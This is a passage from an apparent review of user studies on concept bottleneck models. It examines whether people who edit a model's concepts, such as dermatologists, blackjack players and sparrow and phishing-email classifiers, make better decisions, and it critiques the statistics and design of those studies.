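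Few studies have tested whether people who can correct concepts make better decisions. In the two main studies, people often made the concepts more accurate, but those who edited or could edit the concepts did not decide significantly better than those who only saw them.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors with dermatology expertise, some of them trainees, to diagnose ten skin photographs each. Every photograph showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM trained on SkinCon displayed its diagnosis and its 22 concepts, and the doctors could change each concept's value with a slider from 0 to 1. Half of them also received saliency maps. The model diagnosed seven of the ten images correctly.

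The 12 doctors were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who changed at least one concept scored 78.6%, and the five who changed none scored 78.0%. With groups this small, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. All 12 had the sliders for changing concepts, so the study can't show how they would have done alone or with only the model's diagnosis.

Their edits left concept precision and recall the same or better, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than a dermatologist would. Even a perfect expert might not have done much better. In simulated tests by Shin and colleagues, correcting SkinCon concepts to their true values raised the error of models trained sequentially or jointly.

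The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a CBM suggesting moves. The concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and the right move came from a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score. One model suggested the right move 98.9% of the time. Furby and colleagues trained the other on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, which lowered its accuracy to 81.3%. The participants were in eight groups of 13, and the table leaves out the two groups that also received saliency maps.

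| What participants received | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Displaying the concepts improved play in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.042), which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a *p* of about 0.08, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Players who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited them but didn't (*p* = 0.195).

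With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders did almost nine points better than those who left them alone. That fits the idea that corrections help when there are errors to correct. But both rows come from one group of 13 people who chose for themselves whether to use the sliders, so the difference could easily come from existing differences between the players who edited and those who didn't.

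Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the choice of blackjack. They also object to sliders for yes-or-no facts, because it is unclear what a player means by entering 0.6 for "the dealer's card is a ten". No group played every game without help. In the one game everyone played before the model was switched on, players chose the right move 74.4% of the time, but later games also benefited from practice.

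### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a larger study with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate in each condition won a £5 bonus.

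Both CBMs used six concepts. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", involved judgement, while the bird concepts, such as a striped chest, were visible features. The researchers avoided the mismatch between CUB's species-level labels and individual birds by selecting photographs that showed all the relevant body parts and checking the concept labels by hand.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
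|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than no help, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but the label alone was not (*p* = 0.51). Neither version with concepts was significantly better than the label alone (79%), so the sparrow results don't show that concepts help more than the label does.

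The last two rows isolate the effect of editing, since the groups differed only in whether people could click on a concept to change it. Their results were the same for emails and one point apart for sparrows. Judging by its standard errors, the sparrow study was too small to rule out a true effect of about five points in either direction.

Part of the benefit of concepts may have come from the instructions. Everyone in the sparrow study received three example pictures of each species, but only the two groups with concepts also received a list of six features and the species each one indicates. The list could help participants classify the birds better even if they ignored the model's concepts. It would have been fairer to give the list to all four groups.

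In the email study, showing people the concepts helped them resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time (*p* = 0.047).

This didn't happen with sparrows. Help from the model raised accuracy from 74% to between 85% and 90% on birds the model classified correctly. The overall figures imply that on birds it misclassified, unaided people were right roughly 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for people given the label and 60% for those who could edit. These last differences were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but their direction suggests that people sometimes accepted the model's errors.

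### The people who chose to edit

For sparrows, people classified 88% of birds correctly when they had edited at least one concept and 79% when they had not. This is the most favourable result for editing in either study, but the comparison wasn't randomised. Participants chose when to edit, and may have done so mainly when they could see the features clearly, which would have made those birds easier to classify anyway. For emails, accuracy was 82% with an edit and 83% without.

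About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them raises sparrow accuracy in the editing group to 86%, significantly better than the label alone (*p* = 0.049). But removing the least active people from only one group undoes the random assignment. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the gain, but doubt that it explains all of it, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. That reply is only partly convincing, since a diligent person may gain more from looking closely at a bird than from deciding whether an email has an "operational tone".

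Bogani and colleagues also excluded an unusual number of participants from the sparrow study, 209 of 551, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help. To fill the gaps, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random. An analysis of the first 400, all assigned at random, gave the same results, but it couldn't correct for the uneven exclusions. These probably left unusually careful people in the unaided group, so the study may understate how much the model helped.

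### Corrections and experiments

People edit concepts to explore as well as to correct mistakes. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if someone changed the concept once and left it close to 0 or 1. They counted all other edits, such as moving a slider back and forth, as exploration. Of the dermatologists' 93 edits, 48 were corrections. The doctors with saliency maps made 11 edits, all exploratory, and reversed five of them.

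A larger share of the blackjack players' edits were exploratory with the accurate model (73 of 84) than with the less accurate one (87 of 159). Players generally made fewer edits as the games went on, but the number of edits to wrongly predicted concepts stayed at about two. Furby and colleagues conclude that players first learned how the model responded and then edited mainly where it was wrong, though they acknowledge that the novelty may also have worn off.

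This complicates the finding that human edits made the accurate blackjack model worse. If a player sets a false value to see what the model would suggest, the prediction can be wrong without misleading anyone. A program that replays every edit and scores the final prediction would still count that edit as a failed correction. Researchers could tell the two kinds of edit apart if the interface had separate controls for correcting values and testing hypothetical ones.

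Bogani and colleagues' instructions described editing concepts as a way to explore whether the classification would change, and also asked people who agreed with the answer to fix any concepts they disagreed with. Some edits were therefore not meant to change the answer. People still mostly edited the concepts that needed correcting. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where two of the researchers labelling the same items agreed on only 74% of the values, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones.

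### Trust and over-reliance

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the dermatologists agreed with the model. When the dermatologists edited nothing, they gave the same diagnosis as the model for 82% of the images, although the model was right about only 70%. When they edited concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis for 66%. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But a doctor who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to edit the concepts, so the doubt may have come before the editing.

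Doctors' agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 66% after they edited its concepts, the same as before. The reported rise to 78% counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. With only two possible diagnoses, an edit that flips the prediction guarantees that the doctor's choice will match one of them.

In the blackjack task, agreement rose after people edited concepts, but accuracy improved only with the less accurate model. Furby and colleagues warn that people who don't know a subject well may come to trust a model too much after interacting with it.

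In questionnaires, Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust between the groups that received help. But people who had edited concepts were less inclined than people who received only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 4 rather than 5 for sparrows and 3.5 rather than 4 for emails. Editing a concept requires looking at it closely, and these models made many visible mistakes. On test images of the two sparrows, only about 60% of the concepts the encoder marked as present were in the labels.

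Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model classified correctly, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of accepting the answer by 0.72 among people who could not edit the concepts. Among people who could, wrong concepts made little difference. The difference between the groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.042), and neither group's trend was significant by itself. If the difference holds up, it suggests a benefit of editing that simulated tests would miss, because the model's answer was already right. Someone who can edit a wrong concept can fix it, see that the answer stays the same, and accept the answer.

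Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether a tool helps them. People who could edit sparrow concepts were more confident than people without help. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar result among 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, whose confidence rose significantly with the tool but whose accuracy did not. That tool explains its predictions by showing the importance of each feature, so the study is only indirect evidence about CBMs.

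Displaying a model's confidence can also do harm. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested breast cancer decisions with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores made them trust the system more, rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. A CBM that displays "bone spurs: 98%" might similarly discourage a radiologist from checking the spurs.

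### How many concepts people will check

Bogani and colleagues used six concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the usual CUB experiments. They kept the number low partly because of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 online participants marked which concepts were present in photographs of scenes, then used the concepts to guess which of four classes a model had predicted.

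| Concepts listed | Median time per image | Present concepts that people found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% |

The longer concept lists took more time and lowered the share of concepts that people found. People predicted the model's answer with 63% to 65% accuracy regardless of list length. A group shown example images instead of concepts reached 60% accuracy and needed only 11.6 seconds per image.

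Checking all 112 CUB concepts would take more than two and a half minutes per bird at the same pace as for 32 concepts, or about 78 seconds at Shin and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 seconds per concept. The misses matter more than the time, because someone who overlooks 43% of the concepts that are present and fills in the whole list would mark many as absent that a good encoder had detected correctly. Specialists looking for familiar signs would probably miss fewer, but Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test any.

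One study asked people how many concepts they would like in an explanation, given that longer explanations matched the model more often. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The study recommends keeping explanations below 32 concepts. A model could still use a longer list internally and ask an expert about only a few of its concepts.

### Specialists and simulated specialists

Medical papers sometimes describe a clinician's corrections when no clinician took part. In the "Clinician Intervention" experiment in *NeRD* (2026), a program made the corrections by copying annotations from Derm7pt, the set of skin lesion photographs. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections in each of 73 cases. The program intervened only where both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. Choosing those cases requires knowing the right diagnosis in advance, and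 it also ensures that no correction can change a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) is more explicit that its corrections come from an oracle. Replacing every wrong concept raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. The paper defers tests with radiologists to future work.

In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), eight radiologists reviewed the concepts used by a model called IBUS and revised those they considered wrong. The concepts were descriptors that follow BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. The model then made new predictions from each radiologist's version. Its performance rose with some versions and fell with others, and most of the differences were not significant.

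The paper presents this as evidence that the model is robust to disagreement between readers. It is also evidence that a specialist's revisions don't reliably improve the model. A model whose predictions hardly change when the descriptors do may also hardly respond to a needed correction. The experiment evaluated the model's predictions but did not test whether the radiologists made better diagnoses with them.

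### What an oracle would have achieved

In the sparrow study, the model classified 81.4% of the 59 test birds correctly using the encoder's concepts. Given the true values of all six concepts, its label predictor classified all 59 correctly, which is easy when every bird of a species has the same recorded values. An oracle that corrected every concept would therefore have added almost 19 points. People who could edit the concepts reached 83% on a selection of birds for which the model alone scored 80%.

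Much of this shortfall comes from errors that people left unchanged. They changed a third of the wrong values, or about half if we exclude people who never edited. They also changed some correct values, and they could ignore the new prediction.

For emails, oracle corrections, which replace the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, would have raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. The simulated test therefore correctly separates a task where editing had little to offer from one where it might have helped. It gives a rough upper limit on how much corrections can help by improving the model's answer. A team that finds a low limit can skip the user study, but a high limit is only weak evidence that people will come close to it.

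Users may get closer to the ceiling when they are the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose accuracy rose by 20% to 47% when people edited the concepts behind their own recommendations. Those people knew their own interests, while a dermatologist has to judge a blurred edge from one photograph, without the patient's history.

In the two main studies, people weren't told which concept to check first. Furby and colleagues put the concepts in a scrollable list, and Bogani and colleagues displayed all six at once. In the simulations, correcting concepts in a good order made many corrections unnecessary, so a tool that displayed one well-chosen question might suit people who won't inspect a whole list. Testing this would require a randomised comparison with a tool that showed the same concepts without the question.
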